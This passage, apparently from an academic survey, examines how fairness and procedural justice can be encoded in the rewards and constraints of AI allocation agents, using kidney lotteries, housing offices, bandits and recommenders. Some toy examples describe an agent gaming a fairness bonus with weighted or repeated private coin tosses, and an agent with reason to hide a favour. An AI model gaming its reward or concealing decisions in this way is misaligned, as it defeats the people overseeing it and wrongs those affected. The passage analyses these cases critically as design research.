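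The explanation had mixed effects. Some people learned that a companion had wanted the items they disliked, and viewed the division more favorably. Others had assumed that everyone got their first choice, and viewed it less favorably when they learned that this wasn't so. Ratings then rose for every group in the table when people could change the result, although only 22% of the groups changed it.

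Some of the rise among dissatisfied people is probably a statistical artefact, because people selected for giving low ratings tend to give higher ones the next time even if nothing else changes. But this can't explain the rise among all 71 people, whose average rating of their own shares went from 5.38 to 5.19 and then to 6.00.

The cause of the rise is harder to identify, because the last phase let people experiment, talk to each other and change the result, and every group went through the phases in the same order. Seventeen people said that trying alternatives persuaded them that the algorithm's division might be the best available. Their ratings rose because of what they learned about the result, which fits the instrumental view. Twenty-six described a benefit from having others acknowledge them, which fits that view less easily. The stakes were low, and people might react differently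 if an algorithm were allocating shifts or medical care.

Some effects of the interface give reason to doubt that high ratings are a sign of legitimacy. Twelve people blamed a bad result on the participants for entering the wrong numbers. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and that person agreed. A third participant then pointed out that the giver's score would fall, and the group kept the original division. Lee and colleagues warn that letting people explore alternatives could create the illusion that an algorithm is fair.

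### Equal voice as a share of the policy

Caiata and colleagues take a more formal approach, which doesn't depend on ratings. They study a multi-agent multi-armed bandit, a learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of K options and each choice gives a reward to all N people. It might be choosing a film for a weekly film night. A policy P = (p_1, ..., p_K) gives the probability of each option. If μ_ik is the average reward that person i gets from option k, that person's utility is

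U_i(P) = p_1μ_i1 + ... + p_Kμ_iK.

Let F_i be person i's favourite options, those with the highest average reward for that person. Person i's decision share, β_i(P), is the total probability that the policy gives to the options in F_i.

Equal voice doesn't mean equal decision shares. Instead, each person controls 1/N of the probability and can spend it only on favourites. Let y_ik be the probability that person i contributes to option k. A policy is procedurally fair if someone could choose these contributions, none of them negative, so that three conditions hold:

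1. Everyone has equal influence: y_i1 + ... + y_iK = 1/N for every person i.
2. Contributions go only to favourites: y_ik = 0 if option k is not in F_i.
3. The contributions add up to the policy: p_k = y_1k + ... + y_Nk for every option k.

Suppose Ann and Ben value film A at 1 and film B at 0, while Cal values A at 0 and B at 1. Each of them controls a third of the probability. Ann and Ben put theirs on A and Cal puts his on B, so the procedurally fair policy chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

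Other policies score between 0 and 1. The score is the largest total probability that one can credit to people's favourites, with at most 1/N for each person and at most p_k for each option. Under the policy (1/2, 1/2), one can credit Ann with her full 1/3 from A, which leaves 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of A's probability for Ben. Cal gets his full 1/3 from B, so the score is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 5/6.

The policy that scores 5/6 gives all three people a decision share of 1/2 and a utility of 1/2. The fair policy gives Ann and Ben 2/3 each and Cal 1/3. Ann does better than Cal under the fair policy because Ben's influence also helps her.

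Caiata and colleagues prove that a policy is procedurally fair exactly when, for every group of people, the options that at least one member likes best have a total probability at least as large as the group's share of the population. Ann and Ben are two thirds of the people and both like film A best, so film A needs a probability of at least 2/3.

If people have several favourites, more than one policy can be fair, and some fair policies are wasteful. Suppose Ann likes films A and C equally and Ben likes B and C equally. Showing A half the time and B the other half scores 1. Always showing C also scores 1, and it pleases them both every week. Caiata and colleagues therefore maximise the product of people's decision shares, which is 1/4 for the first policy and 1 for the second. They prove that maximising this product always gives a procedurally fair policy, and that under that policy no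 group could use its proportional share of probability to increase one member's decision share without reducing another member's.

### Compromises and second choices

Maximizing the product of people's decision shares can lead to a very different policy from maximizing ordinary Nash welfare. In an example from the paper, one person values option A at 1 and option B at 0.99, and another values A at 0 and B at 1. If the agent picks B with probability p, their utilities are 1 − 0.01p and p. The product of these utilities, p − 0.01p², is highest at p = 1, so maximizing Nash welfare means always picking B. The first person's decision share is then zero, and so is the product of the shares.

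However, that person still has a utility of 0.99. The procedurally fair policy picks each option half the time, which raises this utility to 0.995 and cuts the other person's from 1 to 0.5. Caiata and colleagues defend such results with the example of children who want the front seat of a car. A child who always gets the second-best seat may be reasonably happy, but never gets a turn in front. This defense is persuasive when the children care about having a turn, but less so when someone barely notices the difference between two options and somebody else loses half their utility.

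The measure handles compromises even less well. Suppose three people each have a different favourite film, which they value at 1 and the others value at 0. All three value a fourth film at 0.9. The procedurally fair policy never shows the fourth film and gives each person an expected utility of 1/3. Always showing the fourth film would give everyone 0.9, but that policy scores 0 on the measure because the film is nobody's favourite. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they treat representation as valuable in itself. But if the three people discussed the choice, they would probably agree on the fourth film, and it is hard to see how any of them could reasonably reject it.

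### Conflicts with equality and total utility

Equal voice is not always compatible with equal utilities or with the highest total utility. Caiata and colleagues prove this with a case in which one person gets a reward of M < 1 from option A and everyone else gets a reward of 1 from option B. With three people and M = ½, the policies are as follows.

| Aim | Probabilities (A, B) | Utilities | Total | Procedural score |
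|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/6, 2/3, 2/3) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Equal utilities | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Highest total utility | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2/3 |

They also compared six objectives on 7,776 synthetic instances. Each instance had two to ten people and two to ten options, and preferences ranged from near agreement to strong disagreement. The average scores were as follows.

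| What the policy optimises | Procedural score | Equality score | Total utility, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of decision shares | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Equality of utilities | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Total utility | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Lowest utility | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Nash welfare | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum that favours the worse-off | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

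The procedural objective scores 1 by design, so its small loss of total utility is more informative, although that depends on how the instances were made. Average rewards came from a distribution centred on 0.5, so even a person's less preferred options were often worth something. On 50 rankings from a real dataset, with assumed rewards of 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1 for first to fourth choices, the procedural policy achieved 90% of the maximum total utility.

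The equality scores show little because the scale is lenient. Each score is 1 minus the average squared gap between people's utilities, after allowing for any gap that no policy could remove. In the three-person case above, the policy with equal voice gives one person a quarter of what the others get and still scores 0.83. In the simulations, even the policy that maximised total utility and ignored equality scored 0.97.

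### Representation without participation

The procedural score depends only on the policy and people's average rewards, so a designer can calculate and optimise it. The welfare of people's average results can represent this score. If each person gets a reward of 1 when the agent picks one of their favourites and 0 otherwise, the expected value of that reward is their decision share, and the agent can maximise the product of these shares. As in Diamond's case, an ordinary expected return can't represent the score, because the score ranks a coin toss between two people's different favourites above always choosing either one.

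The agent can learn people's favourites without asking them anything. Caiata and colleagues' learning algorithm tries each option, records each person's rewards, and keeps a list for each person of the options that could still be their favourite. It uses these lists to maximise the product of decision shares, and occasionally picks an option at random to learn more. With high probability, the number of rounds in which any list is wrong grows more slowly than the total number of rounds. Suppose the film-night agent estimates rewards from how long people stay in the room. Once it has found everyone's favourites, it can score 1 without telling anyone that it is choosing the films or asking for their views.

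The score therefore measures representation (how closely the policy reflects people's favourites) but not participation, because it is the same whether or not people take part in the decision. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study had entered his valuations and the algorithm had used them, but he said the result didn't feel fair because "I never got to tell them what I want". Discussion can also reveal reasons that a list of valuations omits. In another group, a participant explained that she wanted an item for her flight, and a companion decided that she should have it.

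A designer could add a reward for consulting people, but an empty gesture could easily earn it. Like the corrupt housing official who checked the waiting list, an official who has already decided can hold a hearing and leave the same record as one who was open to persuasion. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* says that adding up each side's speaking time in a trial isn't enough, and suggests that the parties themselves could decide whether they had enough opportunity to present their case. Their approval would be hard to fake, though a party who expected to lose would have a reason to withhold it.

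### Whether procedures matter only through their results

Instrumentalists think that a procedure is only as good as its results. The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended this view of democracy. He argues that voting gives people power over others, and that nobody has a right to such power unless its exercise leads to good results. An instrumentalist can still value hearings because they correct mistakes, discourage corruption and make people more willing to cooperate.

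Instrumentalists can also explain most of the experiments. The woman with the traffic ticket was upset, and being upset is a bad result. Chlaß and colleagues held the money fixed across their procedures, but participants may still have enjoyed one procedure more than another. Chlaß and colleagues quote a review by the psychologists Russell Cropanzano and Maureen Ambrose, which concluded that judgements of procedural justice derive "in some sense" from expectations about outcomes. The fact that participants paid for a procedure while expecting identical payoffs is evidence against that conclusion if "outcomes" means payoffs, but not if it includes how people feel.

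The disagreement is clearest when nobody feels wronged. Suppose an agent predicts perfectly how a town would vote on a new road, cancels the vote and builds the road that would have won. The townspeople never find out. An instrumentalist would say that they have lost nothing and may have saved the cost of an election. An opponent would say that the agent wronged them by making a decision that belonged to them. Surveys cannot settle the disagreement, because the townspeople have no complaint to report.

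In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that a fair procedure alone doesn't give a decision authority, because a coin toss is also fair in that it favours nobody. If a town tossed a coin to decide whether to close its hospital, few people would think that anyone had a duty to go along with the result. If voting has authority that a coin toss lacks, its fairness can't be the whole explanation.

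One could reply that a vote, unlike a coin toss, responds to what people want. Estlund instead argues that a democratic procedure has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, and in a way that people with differing reasonable outlooks can accept. A particular law can have authority even if it is mistaken, and the procedure with the best results doesn't automatically have a right to rule, so his view isn't instrumentalism. Estlund denies that knowing best entitles someone to be in charge. His objection would apply to the agent that predicted the vote on the road, however accurate it was.

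The comparison with a coin toss only partly applies to Caiata and colleagues' measure, because the measure responds to people's favourites. A toss between films A and B scored only 5/6 when two of the three people preferred A. But when two people disagree, the policy that scores 1 is a coin toss. When each person has a single favourite, the procedurally fair policy gives each option the same chance as drawing a name from a hat and doing what that person likes best. This seems reasonable for film nights, where everyone eventually gets a turn. If nine people in a town of ten wanted to keep the hospital and one wanted to close it, the policy would have a 10% chance of closing it. The nine could fairly ask why they should be bound by such a draw, and the policy's perfect score for equal voice would not give them a reason.

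## Putting the comparison or the procedure into the outcome

Many of the impossibility results above depend on an incomplete description of what happened. The proof that no expected return favours a coin toss, for example, assumes that the record includes which patient got the kidney but not the toss. A designer can reject that assumption by describing the outcome as "received the kidney by a fair lottery" or "passed over without a hearing", and can make the reward depend on that description.

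### Describing outcomes more finely

Broome (1991) used this reply in *Weighing goods* to defend expected utility theory against Diamond. If Ben gets the kidney by winning a coin toss, nobody has a complaint, but if the hospital simply hands it to him, that is unfair to Ann. These are different outcomes, much as earning £100 differs from stealing it. Suppose a transplant is worth 1 and the unfairness reduces the value by 0.2. Tossing is then worth 1, and handing the kidney to either patient is worth 0.8. This ranking doesn't violate the independence axiom, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the outcomes of handing the kidney to Ann and handing it to Ben.

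Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) draws a related distinction between a culmination outcome, which is only the end result, and a comprehensive outcome, which includes how the result came about and who chose it. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair but unwilling to rush for it herself, even though she ends up in the same chair either way. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point about taking a biscuit. People care whether taking it would be polite, and politeness isn't a property of the biscuit. Someone who takes a biscuit from a full plate but leaves the last one looks inconsistent only if both cases count as a choice between a biscuit and nothing.

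Philosophers have tried to do this for whole moral theories. To "consequentialize" a theory is to rewrite it so that it directs everyone to maximise the good. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes, roughly, the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. They have to be her own, because otherwise she might have to tell one lie to prevent five by other people. James Dreier has defended the view that practically any plausible moral theory can be rewritten this way.

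Making value relative to the agent is easy in reinforcement learning, since a reward already scores one agent's own runs. Infinite disvalue is harder to encode. If the penalty for denying someone a hearing is infinite, a policy with a 1% chance of doing so and a policy with a 50% chance have the same expected return, minus infinity. If the penalty is 1,000, the agent maximizes its return by denying the hearing whenever that gains it more than 1,000.

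Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some moral theories can't be rewritten as consequentialist ones. On his definition, consequentialism gives every agent the same aim, always makes at least one available act right, and requires its verdicts in different situations to fit a single ranking. A theory on which every option is sometimes wrong therefore isn't consequentialist, however finely one describes the outcomes. Someone might hold such a theory if they think that a hospital with one kidney to allocate wrongs somebody whatever it does. A reward could still rank the least bad option highest, but it couldn't represent that option as wrong.

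Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, classify moral theories by which properties of the options matter in each context, and how they matter. Roughly, a theory is consequentialist in their sense if the only properties that matter are those of the options themselves, and not those that depend on context, such as being the last biscuit on the plate. They also describe what they call the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", which means that two theories can permit the same acts for different reasons. An agent that holds hearings because it is rewarded for them could agree, case after case, with an official who thinks that applicants have a right to be heard. They might disagree over an applicant who would rather not have a hearing, since the official could let her waive the right but the agent would lose its reward.

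### Paying an agent to toss a coin

Suppose the hospital's agent can give the kidney to Ann, give it to Ben, or toss a coin to decide, and the record shows whether it tossed. The reward is the number of years the agent expects the transplant to add, 10.01 for Ann and 10 for Ben, plus 1 if the record contains a toss. If the only coin is fair, tossing earns 11.005 on average and giving Ann the kidney without a toss earns 10.01, so the agent tosses. The reward is Markov, and an ordinary learning algorithm could maximise it.

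The trouble starts when the agent has other ways to produce the same record.

| What the agent does | Ann's chance | Expected reward with a bonus for a recorded toss | Expected reward with a bonus for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Ann the kidney | 100% | 10.0100 | 10.0100 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 11.0050 | 11.0050 |
| Tosses a coin weighted 99 to 1 for Ann | 99% | 11.0099 | 10.0495 |
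| Tosses a fair coin in private until Ann wins, up to ten times, and records the last toss | 99.9% | 11.0100 | 10.0139 |

With the bonus for a recorded toss, the agent prefers both dishonest methods to the fair coin, because they direct the kidney to the patient who would gain an extra 0.01 years. If every recorded toss earned its own bonus, the agent would also have a reason to keep tossing and never hand over the kidney.

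The last column replaces that bonus with 4p(1 − p), where p is Ann's chance of getting the kidney. The new bonus is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the result is certain, so the fair coin does best of the four. The description therefore has to include the chance itself. How easily a designer can reward this chance depends on where the randomness comes from.

If an outside device makes the draw and the agent only sets the odds, then choosing p is an action like any other and the bonus is an ordinary Markov reward. If the agent randomises internally, p is a fact about its policy. The designer could copy p into the log, since many learning algorithms calculate the probability of each action before picking one. But the objective would then be

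J(p) = 10 + 0.01p + 4p(1 − p),

which isn't the average of any fixed score for runs described only by who got the kidney. The designer has moved to one of the richer objectives, even though the log still looks like a list of rewards.

A standard learner would also learn the wrong policy from that log. Suppose it currently picks Ann 90% of the time. The bonus is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 whichever patient it picks, so the rewards for the two actions differ only by Ann's extra 0.01 years. A policy-gradient method raises the probability of actions with above-average reward, so it would move towards always choosing Ann while the bonus shrank to zero. To prevent this, the designer has to make the training account for how the bonus changes with p.

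It also isn't obvious whose probabilities to record. If the agent can predict how the outside device will land, it can assign Ann to the winning side. The certificate would still show even odds, even though Ben had no chance given what the agent knew. Hearings raise the same problem because a sham hearing can leave the same record as a genuine one. To tell them apart, the description would have to include how likely the hearing was to change the official's mind.

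### Chances as things people value

Expected utility theory treats a chance p of a good as worth exactly p times the good, provided that the description of the good doesn't mention the chance. Chance-sensitive utility theory drops this restriction and lets people value chances in their own right. If a lottery P gives outcome z_j with probability P_j, its value is

V(P) = P_1 × V(z_1 and P) + ... + P_m × V(z_m and P).

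The value of an outcome may depend on the lottery that produced it. If so, going without a kidney after an even chance of getting one can be better than going without one after no chance.

Suppose a chance p of the kidney is worth √p to each patient. A fair coin toss is then worth about 0.71 each to Ann and Ben, or 1.41 in total, while giving either of them the kidney outright is worth 1. An allocator who only adds up people's good would therefore toss the coin, even without caring about equality. If chances don't have diminishing value, an allocator who cares about equality can still favour the toss by counting chances among the goods to equalise.

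Some independent evidence suggests that chances have diminishing value. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mix. If every mix is equally likely, the overall probability of red is one half for both urns. But the average of √p over the possible mixes is about 0.67, compared with 0.71 for the known urn. This explains the preference for the known urn, though it doesn't establish that chances are good for people in the sense that matters to a hospital.

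The theory rejects the principle that two plans are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands, at least when the description of the results omits the chances. It also has to count the chance as a benefit to somebody. If winning the toss is still worth 1, an average of 0.71 means that losing it is worth about 0.41. That seems a lot to attribute to a patient who doesn't receive a kidney. A function closer to a straight line would reduce the amount, but an allocator who adds up people's good has no reason to toss a coin unless the loser or the winner gets some such credit.

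The theory also doesn't guarantee equal chances. Suppose a chance p is worth √p to Ann but only p to Ben, and both would benefit equally from the kidney. The total value is highest when Ann gets a 25% chance and Ben gets 75%, because the first few percentage points are worth much more to Ann than to Ben. Defenders can say that an allocator seldom knows enough about people's attitudes to depart from equal odds. They also hold that having a chance is good for a person whether or not that person cares about it. If so, the designer can't find the right function just by studying people's choices.

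Summing √p over the patients gives the same number as the concave function of expected utilities that favoured the toss earlier. The square root now represents what a chance is worth to Ann or Ben, rather than the allocator's dislike of unequal prospects. An agent trained on either interpretation would behave the same way, so this is a small example of the underdetermination that Dietrich and List describe.

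### Whether the new descriptions explain anything

A designer could go further and label every possible run "fair" or "unfair", then give the agent a reward of 1 for each fair run. This reward would match the designer's judgements under any notion of fairness that can be applied to one run at a time. But it wouldn't explain what makes a run fair, because the designer would have decided that when labelling the runs. The same method can describe any conduct as maximisation. For example, an official who gives flats only to people whose surnames begin with M can be described as maximising the number of flats that go to such people.

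Broome saw that this threatened his own defence of expected utility theory. He imagines Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences therefore seem circular. Maurice can remove the circle by distinguishing "staying at home" from "staying at home after turning down the mountains". But if people may always draw such distinctions, the requirement that preferences be transitive rules nothing out.

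Broome answers that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice therefore has to show that it is rational to mind turning down the mountains. In the hospital, it is plausibly rational to prefer Ben getting the kidney by a fair toss to his getting it as a favour, but not to prefer his getting it on a Tuesday to his getting it on a Wednesday. A hospital that tossed coins on Tuesdays and did favours on Wednesdays therefore couldn't justify this by saying that the day was part of the outcome.

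Broome's rule keeps the axioms from being empty, but it leaves the designer with the original question. An instrumentalist would deny that it is rational to prefer a hearing that changes nothing, not even anyone's feelings, to no hearing. An opponent would disagree, and the two could both accept the rule yet write different rewards. To apply the rule, the designer has to judge what is worth caring about.

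Even so, some descriptions of an outcome are more informative than others. "Had an even chance" and "spoke before the decision" are simpler than "was treated fairly", and someone can check them without first deciding what fairness is. Unlike a designer who rewards whatever they call fair, a designer who builds a reward from such facts makes a claim about fairness that could turn out to be wrong in a new case.

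Including the procedure in the outcome also makes it harder to learn the reward from people's preferences. Expected utility theory usually derives utilities from a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. But no one can receive "a kidney won on an even chance" with certainty, so the ranking would require people to make comparisons that make no sense. A designer who writes the reward by hand avoids this problem, since the reward only has to score runs that can happen.

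### The conflict with unanimous preference

Suppose a designer has found good descriptions and rewards them. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, defend a theorem from 2001 that covers any function, including a reward, that assigns a number to each complete description of the world, is continuous in the amount of some good, and doesn't depend solely on people's utilities. Such a function must sometimes rank one state of the world above another that everyone strictly prefers to it. This violates the Pareto principle, which, in the form they use, holds that one state is better than another if everyone strictly prefers it.

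The proof is short, and the two housing offices illustrate it:

1. If the function depends on something besides utilities, it must give different values to some pair of states in which everyone is equally well off. Mara and Jon have utilities of (1, 0) in both towns. Suppose the objective adds up their utilities and subtracts 0.5 for a favour. The honest town scores 1 and the corrupt town scores 0.5.
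2. Now give both people in the corrupt town a little more of a good they want, worth 0.1 to each. The utilities there become (1.1, 0.1) and the score rises to 0.7. Continuity ensures that a small enough gift never closes the gap.
3. Mara and Jon are now both better off in the corrupt town, but the objective still ranks the honest town higher.

Describing the world in more detail doesn't avoid the result, because the theorem already allows the function to use a complete description. The argument for the Pareto principle is also strong. A planner who insists on the honest town makes Mara and Jon worse off for the sake of fairness, even though they are the only people with a stake in the flat. Kaplow and Shavell (2003) conclude in *Fairness Versus Welfare* that notions of fairness should not serve as independent principles in assessing policy, and offer an account of why they appeal to people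 anyway.

Their critics dispute the assumptions. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, points out that without the continuity assumption, fairness can break ties. An agent could maximise the sum of utilities and choose the fairer option when two sums are equal. It would never rank a state above one that everyone prefers. But exact ties are rare when an agent estimates utilities from data.

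Chang's own proposal gives fairness more weight. Everyone has a right to the fairest available option, but they can waive it together if they all prefer something else. Mara and Jon may have the corrupt town with its gift if they both prefer it, but if either objects, fairness takes priority over any gain in welfare. Kaplow and Shavell object that a tiny saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this could happen only if everyone agreed to accept the saving.

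This answer is reasonable when people understand what they are waiving. The sudden change is still awkward for an agent that has to estimate preferences, because a slight error about whether Jon gains could reverse its decision. Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, agrees that the original continuity assumption is problematic, but derives a version of the theorem from a different requirement, meant to stop small errors from growing into large ones.

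Chang's proposal also lets the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available. In an example he takes from Sen, a prude would rather nobody read a certain book, but would sooner read it himself than let a less prudish neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it and, failing that, would like to read it himself. If the neighbour can get the book, letting him read it is the fairest option on Chang's view, but both men would prefer that the prude read it. The prude then waives his right not to read it, so the prude reading the book ranks above nobody reading it. If the neighbour can't get the book, the prude keeps his right and the ranking reverses. A reward that followed this theory would have to depend on which options were available as well as which one the agent chose.

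Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) raised a different objection in a comment on the theorem. They accepted the result for a single society with one set of individual utility functions. But many theorists use "welfarism" for the stronger view that the same function of utilities must apply whatever people's utility functions are. One society could maximise the sum of utilities and another the lowest utility, for reasons unrelated to welfare, and neither would violate the Pareto principle. To rule this out, Kaplow and Shavell would need further assumptions, such as independence.

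Kaplow and Shavell agree, but consider the point irrelevant to their purpose. The fairness principles they criticise apply within a society. Someone who thinks the punishment should fit the crime prefers a regime where punishments always fit to one where they never do, even if utilities are identical in both.

Their answer works against that principle, but it is compatible with some kinds of desert. Larry's and Tom's gains counted for 0.8 and 0.6 because Tom was more to blame. If the accident has already happened, the allocator's choice cannot change those weights. The score 0.8u_L + 0.6u_T then rises whenever both men do better, so it never conflicts with the Pareto principle, even though the weights depend on their conduct rather than their welfare. A conflict arises when the morally relevant fact differs between the options, as with favours, hearings and fitting punishments. It also arises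 if someone can have more than they deserve, because a peaked function then counts their further gains as a loss.

### Counting unfair treatment as a loss of welfare

The remaining option is to count unfair treatment as a harm to the person who suffers it, as Broome does. Jon's welfare in the corrupt town is then −h instead of 0, where h is the harm of losing the flat because someone else was given it as a favour.

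Suppose h is 0.3. In the corrupt town, with the gift of 0.1, Mara's welfare is 1.1 and Jon's is −0.2, so Jon no longer prefers that town. The sum is 0.9 in the corrupt town and 1 in the honest town. The objective ranks the honest town higher and depends only on welfare, so it doesn't conflict with the Pareto principle. But these welfare numbers are no longer individual outcomes in the sense used so far, because they depend on how the official decided as well as on what each person received.

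The same move makes it easier to accept Broome's claim that withholding a good can be fairer than giving it to one of two people with equal claims. Piller likens that claim to the point that equality can favour levelling down. If giving Ann the kidney outright harms Ben by h, their welfare is (1, −h), compared with (0, 0) if neither gets it. Withholding the kidney then spares Ben that harm, so it no longer makes Ann worse off without making anyone better off.

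The escape works only if welfare includes everything bad about the unfairness. Suppose the designer counts Jon's loss of 0.3 in his welfare and also keeps the separate penalty of 0.5 for a favour. If the gift in the corrupt town is now worth 0.35 to each person, Mara's welfare is 1.35 and Jon's is 0.05. Both are better off than in the honest town, but the corrupt town's score is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, which is still below the honest town's. If the designer drops the penalty, a large enough gift makes the favour acceptable under the objective, though many people would deny that it is.

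The value of h also depends on what welfare is. If welfare consists of how people feel, Jon loses nothing if he never learns about the favour, and an agent that maximised welfare would have a reason to keep it secret. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, Jon loses something only if he wants an honest procedure, and applicants who have learned to expect favouritism may have stopped wanting one. On a third view, unfair treatment is bad for Jon whatever he knows or wants. This avoids both problems, but the designer then cannot use Jon's feelings or choices to work out how large h should be.

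## Constraints, fixed procedures and audits

A designer who can't say how much unfair treatment harms Jon can still forbid it. The agent's reward then covers only other aims, such as filling flats quickly. Fairness comes from limits on what the agent may do, from a procedure it must follow, or from checks on how it treats people.

### Maximising reward within limits

In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer supplies the ordinary reward, a separate reward R_k for each requirement, and a minimum d_k for that reward's expected return J_k. The agent's problem is to

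maximise J(π) subject to J_k(π) ≥ d_k for every k.

Nashed and colleagues found few attempts to define fairness in this setting. They cite more work on bandit problems, including several methods that guarantee each option a minimum number of selections. Such methods are hard to extend to Markov decision processes because each action also changes the situations the agent faces later.

Suppose an agency's agent assigns a job to Ann or Ben. The agency earns £10 if Ann does it and £8 if Ben does, and its rule is that Ben must have at least a 30% chance of getting the job. If p is Ben's chance, the expected profit is 10 − 2p, so the most profitable permitted policy sets p at 0.3 and earns £9.40 on average. Always choosing Ann breaks the rule, so an agent that couldn't randomise would have to choose Ben every time and earn £8.

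Without constraints, some deterministic policy is always among the best. A constraint can rule out the best deterministic policy but still permit a mixture that includes it. To do as well as the constraints allow, an agent needs to mix at most two deterministic policies under one constraint, and at most m + 1 under m constraints. If the rule concerned Ben's share of many jobs rather than his chance of each, an agent with memory could give him three of every ten jobs without randomising.

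Constraints can therefore impose requirements that no expected return could represent. If the hospital requires each of the two patients to have at least a 50% chance of the kidney, an even lottery is the only permitted policy. A designer can also require that nobody prefer another person's chances to their own, because E[u_i(A_i)] − E[u_i(A_j)] is an expected return. But the designer must again know how much each person values what the others get.

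### When a penalty can replace a constraint

Designers often add a penalty or bonus to the reward instead of imposing a constraint. In the agency's case, the results depend on the form of the penalty or bonus.

| What the agent maximises | Ben's chance at the maximum |
|---|---|
| Profit, with a minimum chance of 30% for Ben | 30% |
| Profit plus £1.90 whenever Ben gets the job | 0% |
| Profit plus £2.00 whenever Ben gets the job | Anything from 0% to 100% |
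| Profit plus £2.10 whenever Ben gets the job | 100% |
| Profit minus £3 × (shortfall of p below 0.3) | 30% |
| Profit minus £10 × (shortfall of p below 0.3)² | 20% |

A bonus for choosing Ben, whatever its size, cannot make the agent prefer giving him a 30% chance to every alternative. With a £2 bonus, the fair policy ties with all the others, including always choosing Ann. Some training methods adjust the bonus, raising it when Ben's chance is too low and lowering it when his chance is higher than necessary. The agent may then swing between always choosing Ann and always choosing Ben. Ben would get about 30% of the jobs during training, but the final policy would be one of the extremes.

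The penalty on the shortfall matches the constraint exactly if its rate is above £2. But it depends on Ben's chance of getting the job rather than on who got it, so it is one of the richer objectives and not a score for single runs. The squared penalty always leaves Ben slightly short, although a higher rate reduces the gap.

An ordinary penalty can replace a constraint that bans something outright, such as sending an untrained worker to handle chemicals. In a finite problem where some policy never breaks the ban, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy obey it, but the penalty may have to be very large. If a shortcut saves £100 and breaks the ban one time in a thousand, the penalty must exceed £100,000. An agent whose policy is only nearly optimal may still break the ban.

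Someone has to choose the 30% and decide what it applies to. If it applies to Ben's average chance over all jobs, the agent could meet it by giving him every night shift and no other jobs. Constraints can also conflict so that no policy meets them all, and the designer must then decide which to relax.

### Constraints that create envy

A rule meant to ensure one kind of fairness can undermine another. In *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) simulated a music recommender and a film recommender, each with about 2,000 users, using data from Last.fm and MovieLens. When each user got the best recommendations for them, no user preferred another's. Adding a heavy penalty for unequal satisfaction cut total satisfaction by 10% on the music data and 5% on the film data. It also left 61% of the music users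 and 13% of the film users preferring someone else's recommendations by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This happens because some users are easier to please than others. To equalise satisfaction, the system gives the easily pleased users worse recommendations than it could, and they would prefer someone else's.

Limits that are the same for everyone don't cause this problem. If each user gets the best recommendations for them within the same limits, nobody envies anyone, because the system could have given each user any other user's recommendations. The problem returns if the limits depend on the user's tastes. In one of Do and colleagues' examples, each category of item must appear in proportion to how much the user likes its items on average. Two users with different tastes then get 0.88 each from their own recommendations, but would get 0.92 from each other's.

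### Procedures chosen in advance

An agent that follows a fixed procedure doesn't need a fairness objective. The designer chooses a rule, people supply the information it requires, and the agent carries it out. For example, a housing office could publish its list of applicants and have an outside body draw the winner, so that the agent only hands over the keys. The agent then couldn't influence the draw itself, but if it could reject forms as incomplete, it could still keep an applicant off the list. People must also decide who is eligible and whether everyone should have the same odds.

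A procedure's guarantee holds only under the conditions assumed in its proof. Taking turns to pick goods ensures envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) if utilities are additive. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) notes that this can fail when utilities aren't additive, even with two people, or when people divide goods and chores together. Suppose Ann and Ben divide a treat worth 2 to each of them and three chores worth −3 each. Ann picks first and takes the treat, Ben takes a chore, Ann takes another, and Ben takes the last. Ann ends up with −1 and Ben with −6. Ignoring one of Ben's chores raises his total only to −3, so he still envies Ann. A variant with two rounds of turn-taking, the second in reverse order, restores the guarantee.

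### Goods that arrive one at a time

Turn-taking also requires all the goods to be available at the start. A food bank has to allocate perishable donations as they arrive, without knowing what will come next. Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues, in *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time*, studied this problem under the following assumptions:

- T indivisible items arrive one by one, and each goes immediately and permanently to one of n people.
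- Each person values each item at between 0 and 1, and values add up.
- The allocator learns everyone's value for an item when it arrives.
- An adversary chooses those values after seeing all the earlier allocations, and tries to make envy as large as possible.

Envy_T is the largest amount by which anyone values another person's bundle above their own after T items. Envy "vanishes" if Envy_T/T approaches zero as T grows.

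Giving each item to a random person achieves this. If T is at least n log T, the expected value of Envy_T is at most a constant times √(T log T / n). Benade and colleagues prove this by showing that the adversary's best strategy is to make everyone value every item at 1. With each item, Ann's lead over Ben then grows by 1 with probability 1/n, shrinks by 1 with probability 1/n, and otherwise stays the same. The difference between their totals is therefore a random walk, and after T items it is typically about √(2T/n). With ten people, this is about 14 after 1,000 items and 141 after 100,000.

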